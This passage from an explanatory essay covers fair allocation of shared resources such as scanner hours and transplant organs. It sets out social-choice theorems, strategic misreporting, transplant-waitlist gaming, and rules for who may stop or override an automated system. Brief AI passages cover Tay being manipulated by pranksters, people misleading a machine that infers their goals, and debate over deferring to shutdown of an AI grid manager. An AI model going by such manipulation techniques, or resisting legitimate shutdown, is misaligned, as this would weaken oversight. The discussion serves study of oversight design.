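The theorem matters more when a system runs for many days. Suppose cancer and orthopaedics share 10 hours on each of two days, and each could use all of them. An hour is worth 6 to cancer and 3 to orthopaedics on the first day, and the reverse on the second. If they split the hours equally each day, each department gets a total benefit of 30 + 15 = 45. If the system maximizes the sum of their benefits, weighted equally, cancer gets the whole first day and orthopaedics the whole second day, and each gets 60. So a rule that divides every day evenly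 can leave everyone worse off over time. Orthopaedics would need to trust that the system will still give it the second day's hours.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

The departments might refuse to put their benefits on any scale and agree only to rank possible timetables. Suppose the board offers them three.

| | Emergency | Cancer | Orthopaedics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 4 hours | 2 hours | 4 hours |
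| Plan B | 3 hours | 5 hours | 2 hours |
| Plan C | 1 hour | 4 hours | 5 hours |

Each department prefers whichever plan gives it more hours. Emergency and orthopaedics therefore prefer A to B, emergency and cancer prefer B to C, and cancer and orthopaedics prefer C to A. Each plan loses a majority vote to one of the others, a problem that the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that the trouble goes far beyond majority voting. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out the conditions that he wanted a procedure to meet when it turns individual rankings into a collective one:

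- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Its result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
- The collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two (*independence of irrelevant alternatives*).
- There is no "dictator," a person whose strict preferences always prevail.

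Arrow proved that no procedure meets all of these conditions when there are three or more options. The board can still decide which condition to give up when it chooses a way of voting on timetables.

Strict priority gives up the last one, because it makes Emergency a dictator in Arrow's sense, though Emergency wants only four hours and leaves the rest to others. The board could instead limit what people vote on. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes Duncan Black's 1948 result that majority voting produces no cycles if the options lie along a line and each voter likes an option less the further it is from her favorite. Questions about a single number, such as how many points a month of waiting should earn, often meet these conditions. With an odd number of voters, the middle voter's favorite then beats every other option. Dividing hours among three departments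 usually doesn't meet them, as the three plans show.

The board can also avoid Arrow's theorem by using more information than rankings. Arrow restricted his procedures to rankings because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. But the hospital has a scale for medical benefit, on which Plan A scores 60, Plan B 63 and Plan C 48. The theorem does not apply to a rule that uses these figures. The departments may not accept the scale, but they can argue about it using medical evidence.

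Even voting can use benefit figures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a result by Brighouse and Fleurbaey for choices between two options. If each vote counts in proportion to the voter's stake, meaning the difference the choice makes to her, the option with the greater total benefit wins. In the earlier example, where the cancer and orthopaedic patients voted to leave emergency with nothing, cancer would have had six hours either way, so its patients had no stake in the choice. With votes weighted this way, the emergency patients would have won by 36 to 12. The earlier weighted vote went wrong because it gave each patient one fixed weight for every choice. But somebody would have to calculate new stakes for every vote, using the same benefit scale that the greatest-total rule needs.

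### When the parties expect different things

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the principals share the same beliefs. Critch and Russell show that when beliefs differ, maximizing a fixed weighted sum of the principals' utilities can produce an allocation that every principal expects to be worse than some alternative.

In Critch and Russell's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot halves the cake, each gets 20. If it promises the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer the second policy before they see the cake, although neither cares about its color. A robot that always gave equal weight to Alice's and Bob's values would not follow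 that policy, because once it saw the cake, it would choose the total of 40 from halving it over the 30 from giving it all to one person. Critch and Russell prove that no other fixed weights give both of them 27.

Their general result is that a Pareto-optimal policy must, at each step, maximise

*w*₁ · P₁(*o*) · E₁ + *w*₂ · P₂(*o*) · E₂

Here P₁(*o*) is the probability the first principal's beliefs gave to what the machine has since observed, and E₁ is the benefit she would now expect from an action. The second principal's terms are defined the same way. So the machine multiplies each principal's starting weight by how well that principal predicted events.

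Suppose two farms share a reservoir and start with equal weights of 0.5. The first farm gives rain a probability of 0.9 and the second gives it 0.3. If it rains, multiplying each farm's weight by its probability produces 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. After scaling to add up to 1, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. If the farms make the same forecasts the next day and it rains again, the weights become 0.9 and 0.1. If the first day had been dry, the weights after that day would have been 0.125 and 0.875.

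The arithmetic looks like Bayes' rule, the standard way to update beliefs on new evidence, but it changes how much each farm's interests count rather than whose weather forecast the machine trusts. The farm that predicted rain gets a larger claim on the water, while the machine keeps using the other farm's own forecasts to judge what would benefit that farm.

The losing farm agreed to the policy and expected to gain from it, but it may not accept the result later. Critch and Russell attach the condition that the principals remain willing to uphold the deal after the bets have been settled. They leave to future work the case where principals keep some control over the machine once it is running, as they do in most shared systems. A farm whose weight has dropped from one half to one tenth in two days has an obvious reason to stop the machine.

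The agreement may also have been worth little to begin with. Philosophers use the term *spurious unanimity* for cases where people agree only because their beliefs conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two men who both want to fight a duel because each overestimates his chance of winning. The cake deal is similar. If the probability that the cake is red is *p*, Alice's expected benefit is 30*p* and Bob's is 30(1 − *p*). These always add up to 30, whereas halving the cake gives each of them 20, so no value of *p* makes the deal better for both. They both like it only because at least one of them is badly wrong about the probability.

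Two companies can reasonably make such a bet with their own money. It is harder to defend in a hospital, where the department heads would make the forecasts and patients would lose the scans. Critch and Russell also assume that the principals know one another's beliefs and have finished revising them, but departments that disagree about tomorrow's admissions may have looked at different records. The board would do better to fix the weights and have the departments work from a shared forecast.

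### Early attempts to ask people for weights

None of these theorems supplies the weights, so somebody has to choose them. In kidney exchanges, where patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors, a committee often sets the weights ad hoc. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) tried asking the public instead.

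They first asked 100 people online which facts about patients should count. The most popular answers were age, health-related behavior such as drinking, and general health. They then described eight imaginary patients who differed in these ways and asked another 289 people to choose between every pair. They used the answers to calculate a score *p* for each type of patient with the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which the chance that people choose patient *i* over patient *j* is *pᵢ* / (*pᵢ* + *pⱼ*). A 30-year-old who rarely drank and was otherwise healthy scored 1. The same patient with skin cancer in remission scored 0.24, and a 70-year-old heavy drinker with skin cancer in remission scored 0.003.

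These scores measure how often people would choose one patient over another, not the value of saving each patient. If one patient's score is about four times another's, about four people in five would choose the first patient, but they might all think the choice a close one. Freedman and colleagues make this point, and they used the scores only to break ties between plans that achieved the greatest possible number of transplants. They had never asked their respondents whether one young patient should count for more than two old ones.

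In simulations of five years of matching, the weighted program and the ordinary one both matched about 62% of pairs overall, but the weighted program matched the highest-scoring patients nearly twice as often as the lowest-scoring ones. Almost all of the difference was among pairs whose blood types made them hard to match. The results hardly changed when the researchers replaced the scores with nearly equal numbers in the same order, from 1 down to 0.993. Likewise, the greatest-total rule for the scanner produces the same timetable for benefits of 9, 6 and 3 as for benefits of 1, 0.999 and 0.998. But under equal benefit, the exact numbers would matter a great deal.

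The other well-known early attempt was at 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that sends surplus food from shops to organisations such as food pantries. Its dispatchers chose the recipients by hand, and 20% of the recipient organisations received 70% of the donations. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes how the researchers built a matching program with the charity's staff, volunteers, donors and recipient organisations.

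Each participant got a model of their own views. Participants compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in factors such as travel time, poverty rate and weeks since the last donation, and software learned weights from their choices. Many also wrote their own scoring rules. Of the 15 who compared both versions, 10 preferred the learned model and the other five preferred their own rules. When a donation arrives, all 23 models rank the possible recipients, and the program combines the rankings by *Borda count*. With *m* options, each model's first choice gets *m* − 1 points, its second gets *m* − 2, and so on down to zero. A human dispatcher then sees the 12 highest scorers and decides.

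Borda count does not satisfy Arrow's independence condition. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one option beats another by 52 points to 51 among 15 voters. The result reverses when a single voter moves other options in their ranking without changing the order of these two. The models' ranking of a third pantry could therefore decide which of two others gets the charity's bread.

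The participants also decided how much each group's models should count. All but one thought the groups should have unequal shares, and on average they gave 46% of the votes to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Only three staff members took part, compared with eight people from recipient organisations, so each staff member's model had about 15 votes out of 100 and each recipient organisation representative's had three. The people who eat the food had no models of their own and were represented by staff of the recipient organisations.

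Lee and colleagues ran the program on 1,760 past donations and compared its choices with the dispatchers'. On an inequality scale from 0 (every organisation gets the same number of donations) to 100 (one organisation gets them all), the dispatchers scored 68 and the program 42. The program also sent more food to poorer areas, and its median trip was slightly shorter, at 5.5 miles instead of 6.15. Because the test used old records, it doesn't show what would have happened if real volunteers had been offered those trips. Still, the results suggest that the dispatchers could have distributed donations more equally without making trips longer. The researchers attributed part of the inequality to memory, since dispatchers tended to think of organisations they had used recently.

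In the interviews, one staff member thought about daily operations when she compared pairs of recipients, and she gave travel time a lot of weight. When she wrote a scoring rule, she favored poverty and income. She eventually chose the model based on her comparisons as more practical. If her weights depend on how researchers ask the question, it is hard to say which ones the system should treat as hers.

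### Weighing results instead of patients

*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) argues that surveys like these should ask about a policy's overall results, because people who choose between two patients are designing the allocation rule with little idea of what it will do across thousands of cases. The researchers asked people to choose between the results of two policies, then used software to find a policy that would produce the results those people wanted.

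For instance, one policy might gain 9.7 years of life per donated heart and another 10.4. The second might also lead to fewer deaths on the waiting list but give fewer transplants to patients from disadvantaged communities. After each answer, the program discards the weights that answer rules out and chooses a new comparison. The 26 respondents, recruited through academic communities, needed about 40 comparisons each. Their average weights were as follows.

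| Result | Average weight |
|---|---|
| Years of life gained per donor | 0.37 |
| One-year survival on the waiting list | 0.28 |
| Share of patients transplanted within a year | 0.12 |
| Transplants for biologically disadvantaged patients | 0.10 |
| Transplants for socio-economically disadvantaged patients | 0.09 |
| Short distance from donor to recipient | 0.04 |

Each person's weights predicted about 76% of that person's answers to 10 further questions. Language models that also read respondents' written explanations did no better than these weighted sums.

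The researchers then trained a neural network to allocate hearts according to the average weights, and tested it in a simulation based on US records from April to December 2019. It achieved 95% of the score a planner with perfect foresight could have reached, while the current US policy achieved 66%. But a simpler rule, which always chose the patient with the most predicted years of life to gain, reached 92% without using the survey, so most of the improvement came from considering life-years. The survey's clearest contribution was to fairness, since 66.2% of socio-economically disadvantaged patients received a transplant under the trained policy, compared with 60.8% under the simpler rule.

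These scores also use the survey's own weights to measure success, so they can't show that the weights are right. To combine the respondents' weights, the researchers scaled each person's weights to add up to 1 and took the average. This method makes a comparison between people, because it counts someone who cares enormously about the results exactly as much as someone who barely cares. The researchers, rather than the respondents, made this choice, which is reasonable and much like giving everyone one vote.

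Asking only about overall results also gives people no way to object to the use of a particular fact about a patient. Someone may object to ranking patients by their drinking even if doing so improves overall results. Freedman and colleagues began by asking which facts about a patient were acceptable to use, and most of their respondents would not have used race. A hospital could ask people which facts to exclude, then ask about overall results to set weights on the remaining facts.

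Averages can hide a lot of disagreement. In the heart survey, the weight on waiting-list survival averaged 0.28 with a standard deviation of 0.20, so many respondents were far from the average. *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives* (2026) reports similarly wide differences among eleven stakeholders in energy planning. One declined to weight the environmental objectives because long experience in the field made it hard to state a general preference.

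A rule-maker can at least check whether a disagreement affects the outcome. If the other two departments each have a weight of 1, any weight below 2 for orthopaedics produces the same scanner timetable. Board members who favor 0.8 and 1.7 therefore don't need to resolve their disagreement, but choosing between 1.7 and 2.3 would change who gets six hours of scanning. Once people know that their answers will affect the allocation, they also have a reason to distort them. *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (2026) warns that the priorities people report in such surveys may not be their true ones, and that people may also try to influence which facts about patients count.

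## Can people get more by exaggerating their needs?

The board's rule works as intended only if the departments report their needs honestly. Suppose the head of orthopaedics knows that the board serves the department with the highest reported benefit per hour first. She reports that an hour is worth 7 to her patients when it is really worth 3, so her department moves ahead of cancer and gets six hours. Emergency keeps its four and cancer gets none. The true total benefit falls from 72 to 36 + 18 = 54.

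Under proportional shares, she can gain from a different lie. If she asks for 12 hours instead of 6, the requests add up to 22, and her share rises from 3.75 hours to 10 × 12/22 = 5.45. She can use all of it, because her patients need six. But if the other two departments also double their requests, each department gets its original share, and the hospital can no longer tell from the requests how much scanning its patients need.

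Neither lie helps under equal hours. That rule ignores reported benefits, and each department already gets 3.33 hours, less than it asked for, so asking for more changes nothing. A rule is *strategy-proof* if nobody can ever gain by misreporting. Equal hours produces a total benefit of 60, compared with 72 under the board's rule when departments are honest and 54 when orthopaedics lies.

### Why voting invites strategy

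The departments could vote on complete timetables instead, but voting has the same weakness. In the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a theorem about any procedure that meets three conditions:

- It can choose among at least three outcomes.
- People may rank those outcomes in any order.
- It always picks a single outcome, without using chance.

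The *Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem* states that under such a procedure, either one person always gets her favorite possible outcome, or someone can sometimes do better by misreporting her preferences.

Of the three plans that the board offered earlier, emergency likes Plan A best, cancer likes B and orthopaedics likes C. Suppose each department has one vote and the board adopts Plan A if there is a tie. Honest votes produce a three-way tie, so cancer gets Plan A and two hours, its worst result. If cancer votes for Plan C instead, C wins and cancer gets four hours. Cancer has to guess how the others will vote, but that isn't hard with only three departments.

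The board could draw a department by lot and adopt its favorite plan, though this isn't an attractive solution. Everyone would then vote honestly, since a vote counts only if its department is drawn. Gibbard showed in 1978 that all strategy-proof lotteries are roughly of this kind. As Fickinger and colleagues state his result, such lotteries mix procedures in which one person chooses with procedures that allow only two outcomes.

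### When people want only so much

The theorem does not apply to equal hours because the departments' preferences are what economists call *single-peaked*. Each department wants a certain number of hours, likes a share less the further it falls short of that number, and would rather not have hours it cannot fill.

Equal hours is one case of the *uniform rule*, which the economist Yves Sprumont analyzed in 1991. *Obvious manipulations, consistency, and the uniform rule* (2024) describes it as giving each claimant either the amount it wants most or a common amount that makes the shares add up to the total. The common amount is a ceiling when claimants want more than there is, and a floor when they want less. For example, if three departments must cover 10 weekend shifts and would prefer 1, 2 and 4, they get 3, 3 and 4.

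A department gains nothing by lying when requests are capped at a common ceiling. If it already gets what it wants, it has no reason to lie. If it is held at the ceiling, it cannot raise the ceiling by asking for more, and it gets less if it asks for less than the ceiling. Proportional shares lack this protection. *Not obviously manipulable allotment rules* (2023) classes them as *obviously* manipulable, meaning that a claimant can spot a profitable lie just by comparing the best result of lying with the best result of honesty, or the worst with the worst.

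The uniform rule cannot respond to urgency. Chen (2026), in *Individual incentives and uniform gains under symmetric constraints*, proves that for two to six claimants, a version of the uniform rule is the only rule that is strategy-proof, efficient and symmetric between claimants. "Efficient" here means only that no change would please one claimant without displeasing another. So if the board insists on all three properties, it cannot give emergency extra hours just because emergency says they are worth more.

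The rule also misses useful trades when there are several resources. Suppose two departments each want all 10 scanner hours and all 10 theatre hours. Applying the rule to each resource separately gives each department five scanner hours and five theatre hours, even if one cares mostly about the scanner and the other mostly about the theatre. However, *Pareto-undominated strategy-proof rules in economies with multidimensional single-peaked preferences* (2025) shows that no other strategy-proof rule would make some claimants better off without making others worse off.

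Single-peaked preferences also help when a board votes on a weight. Suppose three members think a month of waiting should earn 2, 3 and 7 points. If the board takes the average, it gets 4, and the third member can raise that to 8.3 by saying 20. If it takes the middle answer, it gets 3 whether she says 7 or 20.

### Charging for the harm to others

Payments are the other classic way to stop people from gaining by exaggerating. The *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism* keeps the greatest-total rule but charges each claimant for the benefit that others lose because of its claim.

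If orthopaedics reports 7 per hour, it gets six hours that would have been worth 36 to the cancer department, so it pays 36. Those hours are really worth only 18 to orthopaedics, so it ends up 18 worse off than if it had told the truth, received no hours and paid nothing. If the hours really were worth 7 each, orthopaedics would pay 36 for a benefit of 42 and end up 6 better off. The price depends only on what the other departments report, so orthopaedics cannot lower it by lying.

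Departments that report their needs honestly also pay. Without emergency, orthopaedics would get four more hours, worth 12 to it, so emergency pays 12. Cancer pays 18 for the six hours that orthopaedics would otherwise get.

The scheme assumes that money is worth the same to everyone, and Fickinger and colleagues note that willingness to pay is a poor guide to need when wealth is unequal. A cancer department with research grants could outbid an emergency department whose patients are in more danger. The charges would also come out of budgets that pay for care, and a department head may not mind a high price when spending the hospital's money. The scheme can't be used for organs in the United States because Congress has banned their sale, as McMichael points out in *Stealing Organs?*.

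### Learning from what people do for themselves

Fickinger and colleagues looked for a way to keep people honest without payments or assumptions about the pattern of their preferences. In the main version of their *multi-principal assistance games*, each person first does some work that benefits her and gives the machine evidence of what she values. The machine then acts to maximise the sum of everyone's benefits.

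If people care much more about what the machine will do afterwards than about their own work, their work is effectively a vote. Gibbard's theorem then implies that any procedure without an element of chance gives someone a reason to mislead the machine, unless it limits the machine to two courses of action or lets one person choose.

Fickinger and colleagues simulated two people moving around a small grid, with a machine that used a standard method to infer goals from behavior. When the two had similar tastes, the second person did best by acting naturally. When their tastes conflicted, she did better by acting as if she liked some things more than she did. The researchers also showed that a computer can quickly work out how to mislead the machine this way, so the difficulty of doing so can't be relied on to prevent exaggeration.

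Honesty survives if lying costs people enough in their own work. Let β be how much a person's own work matters to her relative to the machine's action, M the largest benefit an action can bring, and γ the smallest gap between anyone's best action and a worse one. The condition is

β > M / γ

In the simplest case, with one action each, a lie costs at least βγ and can gain at most M.

Suppose orthopaedics gets a benefit of 6 from one scanner setting, 4 from a second and nothing from a third. It runs a trial session alone, and then the software chooses one setting for a session that all departments share. If orthopaedics pretends to prefer another setting, it loses at least 2 in the trial and can gain at most 6 in the shared session. It therefore has no reason to pretend if the trial matters to it more than three times as much as the shared session. Running more than six trials also removes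 the incentive if the software goes by each department's most frequent choice, because orthopaedics would have to fake at least half of them to mislead it and would lose more than it could gain.

Smaller stakes also reduce the incentive to vote strategically. With three voters and three options, a third of the possible preferences give a voter some reason to do so when votes have no other consequences. The share falls to a ninth when her own action matters as much as the group's.

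Much of this analysis uses a *bandit* setting, in which people repeatedly choose from a fixed set of actions. In this setting, the machine can't learn enough from people's choices, even when they are honest. In one example, two people value three actions at (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4, 0.6). The middle action has the highest total value, 0.8, but neither person ever picks it. A machine serving one person loses nothing by watching her and then copying her favorite, but a machine serving several people this way can keep choosing badly forever. The proposed remedy is to let each person benefit from each action only once, so that she works down her list and reveals her whole ranking. The resulting guarantee weakens as the number of actions grows.

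The setting also assumes that people know exactly what each action is worth to them and that everyone's benefits can be added into one total, which means comparing one person's benefit with another's. During the trials, nobody else can use the scanner while orthopaedics is using it to show what it likes.

### What insistence is worth as evidence

A third request from the head of orthopaedics for two hours on the scanner gives the software little new information except that she has time to write. If the software gives way to whoever objects most, departments will learn to object, and the one whose staff are too busy with patients to do so will lose hours. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from Twitter users in 2016, failed in a similar way. According to Fickinger and colleagues, pranksters taught it to make racist remarks within a day by sending it many extreme messages.

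People can also exploit a deferential system in less obvious ways. An airline can keep a landing slot by not reporting a cancelled flight, and a stranger in a group chat can claim to be the boss.

The scheduling software can still accept new facts about patients while ignoring how often or how urgently somebody repeats a request. The board could also require departments to give something up in return for what they request. If orthopaedics can get an hour today only by giving up one next week, its request shows that today's hour matters more to it.

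### Intensive care beds and balloon pumps

Transplant waiting lists provide some of the best real-world evidence of gaming. Before March 2002, American liver patients in intensive care had priority over all other patients, however ill those patients were. *Manipulation of the Organ Allocation System Waitlist Priority*, a 2018 ethics paper from the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets US organ allocation rules, recounts allegations that three Chicago hospitals falsely reported patients as critically ill. According to press reports, some of one hospital's intensive care patients spent their weekends at home. The hospitals denied wrongdoing but paid penalties.

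In 2002 the network replaced intensive care status with a score based on blood tests. Snyder, in *Gaming the Liver Transplant Market*, compared the year before with the year after. The share of transplant recipients who came from intensive care fell from 24.4% to 13.4%, even though recipients were slightly sicker on average. The drop was largest where several hospitals competed for the same livers.

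| Local area | Recipients from intensive care, before and after | Average sickness score of those patients, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| One transplant hospital | 13.8% → 10.4% | 29.4 → 30.7 |
| Several transplant hospitals | 26.8% → 14.1% | 26.0 → 31.3 |

Competing hospitals had apparently been putting healthier patients into intensive care, and stopped when it no longer gave them priority. The practice wasted intensive care beds, but Snyder found no evidence that it had sent livers to the wrong patients. Each hospital seems to have raised the priority of its own sickest patients, and the efforts cancelled out, much as when all three scanner departments double their requests.

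Blood tests did not end the problem, because hospitals could still raise a patient's official score above the laboratory result. In 2013 a new policy made it easier for patients above a certain score to receive livers from elsewhere. McMichael found that the number of patients above that score jumped immediately, and that patients at hospitals facing more competition were more likely to cross it.

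Heart allocation has gone through several rounds of exaggeration and rule changes. In 1999 the rule-makers narrowed the most urgent category and began to require verification, and *New Policy Curbs Exaggeration of Heart Transplant Urgency* reports that exaggeration then appeared to stop. But whether a patient qualified for the top category still depended partly on their treatment. According to the transplant network's ethics paper, doctors used a risky heart catheter more often once it earned patients priority. The category was meant for patients expected to live less than a week, yet by 2018 some patients in it were waiting 6 to 12 months.

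In October 2018 the network replaced its three urgency levels with six, partly to reduce *exceptions*, in which a hospital asks for a higher status than the standard criteria allow. Coemans, Musunuru and colleagues (2023), in *Are exceptions justified in the current heart allocation system?*, cite earlier figures showing that the share of recipients with an exception instead rose from 10% to 32%. Under the new rules, patients could also qualify for the second-highest status by having a balloon pump, a device that supports a failing heart. *Waitlist mortality and post transplant survival* found that use of the pump rose from 12% to 42% after the change among urgent patients who were not on the most intensive form of life support. *The Impact of the New Heart Allocation Policy* found that the share of candidates in the second-highest status was about 14 percentage points higher than planners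 had expected.

These figures don't prove that patients were less ill than their doctors claimed. In the same comparison of urgent patients, deaths and similar losses on the waiting list fell from 19% to 7%. The pumps may have kept people alive, the urgent group may have come to include healthier patients, or fewer people may have died waiting because the wait fell from 71 days to 19.

Coemans and colleagues used records of 17,116 candidates to compare patients with exceptions to patients who met the standard criteria. In the two highest statuses, patients with exceptions died or became too ill for a transplant at a rate about a quarter lower than the others, but still far higher than patients one status down. In the next two statuses, patients with exceptions did worse than those who met the standard criteria. They concluded that high-priority exceptions were appropriately placed. On this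 evidence, many exceptions go to sick patients whom the standard criteria miss, so exaggeration cannot explain the whole increase.

A balloon pump is also a real treatment, so a doctor who fits one partly to raise her patient's priority is not lying when she reports it. An auditor would find nothing wrong in her records, but her patient would face the risk of complications. The ethics paper notes that doctors may feel forced to do this because others do.

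### Checking claims

Audits can deter false reports if the penalty is large enough. Suppose the board checks one orthopaedic request in four before the scanner opens. An undetected lie gains 18, so lying gains an average of 0.75 × 18 = 13.5. To deter lying, the penalty for being caught must exceed 13.5 ÷ 0.25 = 54, which is equivalent to 18 hours of orthopaedic scanning. If the board took those hours from the department, patients would lose scanning time because of the department's lie.

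Checking a claim too late can harm other people, as exceptions for heart transplant candidates show. When a hospital requests an exception to a patient's priority status, the requested status takes effect at once, and a regional board reviews it afterwards. *High Rate of Transplantation Prior to Review of Status Exception Requests* (Ahn, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) examined 8,269 patients with such requests. A quarter of them received a heart before the board had received the paperwork. Boards approved 96.9% of all applications, but 115 patients received hearts on requests that a board later denied. Those 115 hearts could have been offered to 7,381 other candidates, of whom 117 died or became too ill for a transplant within six weeks.

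The argument for deferring to the doctor first is that a dying patient cannot wait for a committee. Ahn and colleagues found that only 1.1% of patients died or deteriorated too far before their applications arrived, although the system gave these patients priority in the meantime. They favor reviewing requests in advance, as a national board has done for non-standard liver requests since 2019. Since then, decisions have become faster, fewer requests have been approved, and deaths on the waiting list have not changed.

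The network has also tightened the evidence it requires. Under OPTN's *Amend Adult Heart Status 2 Mechanical Device Requirements* (2023), doctors must generally show that drug treatment failed before a patient with a balloon pump can get the second-highest status. The rule also covers similar devices, because OPTN wanted to keep hospitals from switching to another one. OPTN's board approved the change in December 2023, but the target date for starting it was September 2025.

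By July 2025, exceptions accounted for more than 60% of adult assignments to the highest status and more than half of those to the second (OPTN, 2025). The network's heart committee was considering advance review, a national board for adults and a score that predicts urgency. Ahn and colleagues recommend a recently published score that ignores which treatment the doctor chose, so a patient would not move up just because a doctor fitted a pump. The committee's December 2025 agenda included planning for changes to exceptions and review boards (OPTN, 2025).

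## When should one person be able to stop or override the system?

Somebody has to be able to halt a malfunctioning system quickly, because there may be no time to review the request first. But halting it can also do great harm, and the person giving the order may be mistaken, for instance because they misread a gauge. Critch and Krueger imagine a powerful AI system that manages a city's electrical grid. They warn that if it deferred to a single human about whether to shut down, many people could suffer or die.

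They also worry about abuse, since anyone who gains control of the switch can threaten to use it. They would give it only to secure and trustworthy institutions, and keep a way to take it back. They see the danger as a reason not to build systems whose sudden shutdown would cause widespread harm. But cities already depend on their grids, so the practical choice is mostly who holds the switch and what happens after someone uses it.

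One argument for making a system easy to stop is that it can make errors it cannot detect. *Believing in Analytics*, by Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, describes how pricing software listed a textbook at $23 million and thousands of products at £0.01. The second error cost many small sellers up to £100,000. A shop assistant would have spotted either mistake at once, but the software detected nothing wrong and so had no reason to ask for help. The off-switch game offers little protection here because, as *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes, its case for deference weakens when a machine is overconfident.

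Software also works much faster than people do, a problem the mathematician Norbert Wiener raised in 1960. If five managers had to agree before anyone could stop the pricing software, it might sell thousands of products at a penny while four of them tried to reach the fifth.

Critch and Krueger suggest that shutting down some systems might require every overseer to agree, while any one overseer might be able to shut down others. They also see a benefit in letting any member of a diverse committee stop the system, since this would restrain a member willing to take risks that the others would refuse.

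### How many people should have to agree?

Suppose 20 people can stop the hospital's scheduling software, and each independently has a 1% chance on any given day of wrongly believing that it is malfunctioning. If any one of them can stop it alone, somebody will wrongly do so on about 18% of days (1 − 0.99²⁰), which is more than once a week. If two must agree, a wrongful stop happens on about 1.7% of days, or six times a year.

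But requiring agreement means missing more real dangers. If three people each notice a real danger half the time, at least one of them will notice it 87.5% of the time, but at least two will notice it only 50% of the time.

| People who must agree | Days with a wrong stop (20 people) | Real dangers caught (3 people) |
|---|---|---|
| One | 18% | 87.5% |
| Two | 1.7% | 50% |
| Three | 0.1% | 12.5% |

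Requiring a second signature to stop the system is much less likely to leave a danger unstopped when the group is large. If 20 people each independently noticed half of all dangers, at least two would notice all but about one danger in 50,000. The hospital should therefore worry less about a two-person rule at noon, when the desk is full, than at night, when two people are on duty and one is asleep.

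The best rule also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose the three people each make a wrong stop on 1% of days, and a real danger arises on one day in 1,000. Compared with a two-person rule, letting any one of them stop the software catches an extra 37.5% of dangers but adds wrong stops on about 2.9% of days. The one-person rule is better only if missing a danger is at least 78 times as bad as a wrong stop.

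The scanner could easily pass that test. If the desk has a good paper list, a wrong stop wastes a few minutes, whereas a missed fault might result in an MRI booking for a patient with a pacemaker. A city grid would probably fail the test, because cutting the power can itself kill people. The grid example is a strong argument against letting one person shut down a system when doing so cuts the power, but a much weaker one when people can take over safely.

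### Why well-meaning people stop too often

The 20 people in that example make random mistakes, but a problem arises even when everyone thinks carefully. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group whose members all want only the common good and can each take a step that affects everyone. They show that if each member acts on her own judgment, the group takes the step more often than it should, which they call the *unilateralist's curse*. The person who acts tends to be whoever most overestimates the benefit, just as the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overvalued the item. Armstrong (2016) begins *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse* with that comparison.

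Suppose five engineers can each shut down the software that runs a city's water pumps, and shutting it down today would have a net value of −2. Each engineer's estimate of that value is equally likely to be correct, 3 too high or 3 too low. An engineer whose estimate is 3 too high thinks a shutdown has a value of +1, so she shuts the software down. A single engineer would make this mistake a third of the time. If all five judge and act independently, the chance that at least one makes it is 1 − (2/3)⁵, or about 87%.

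A majority vote would reduce the chance of wrongly stopping the pumps to 21%. Averaging the engineers' estimates would reduce it to 2.5%, because the average takes account of how strongly each engineer favors or opposes a stop. One who thinks stopping is worth −5 outweighs several who think it is worth +1.

Requiring everyone to agree creates the opposite problem, since any one engineer can then keep the pumps running. If a shutdown were really worth +2 and the engineers made the same errors as before, at least one of the five would refuse 87% of the time.

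Effective Altruism Concepts' *Unilateralist's curse* suggests that members of a group deliberate before acting, adopt a procedure for deciding together, or make a habit of deferring to one another. Engineers can do this before a planned shutdown but may not have time when a pipe bursts.

Some people think the curse is overstated. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that it does not afflict every group whose members can act alone, because people who know they are fallible will act more cautiously. An engineer who sees that four colleagues have had the same readings and done nothing should ask herself why. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* goes further in its title, and observes that people tend to cite the curse when they want to restrain someone else. The objection has some force for emergency stops, because the one engineer who wants to stop may be the only one standing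 beside the pump, and her colleagues' inaction is weak evidence if they cannot see what she sees.

Both the curse and the earlier percentages depend on people making mistakes independently. Suppose instead that all 20 people at the hospital rely on the same display, which shows a false fault on 1% of days, and that they make no other mistakes. Somebody then wrongly stops the software on 1% of days instead of 18%. But requiring two people, or even all 20, to agree no longer prevents wrong stops, because they all see the same false fault.

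Shared errors also make it easier to miss a danger. If three people depend on one alarm that works half the time, they catch 50% of dangers between them. With three independent alarms that each work half the time, they would catch 87.5%. A second signature adds almost nothing if the second person signs because she trusts the first. It helps more if the two people check different things, for example if the desk clerk looks at the bookings while a radiographer looks at the scanner.

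### Stopping the system or redirecting the resource

People have less reason to misuse a stop than a redirection, because a stop gives nobody an extra scanner hour, while someone who redirects an hour may benefit from it. A short stop is also easier to undo. Both differences favor letting one trained person stop a system but requiring more for a redirection, such as a second person's approval or the consent of the department that would lose the hour.

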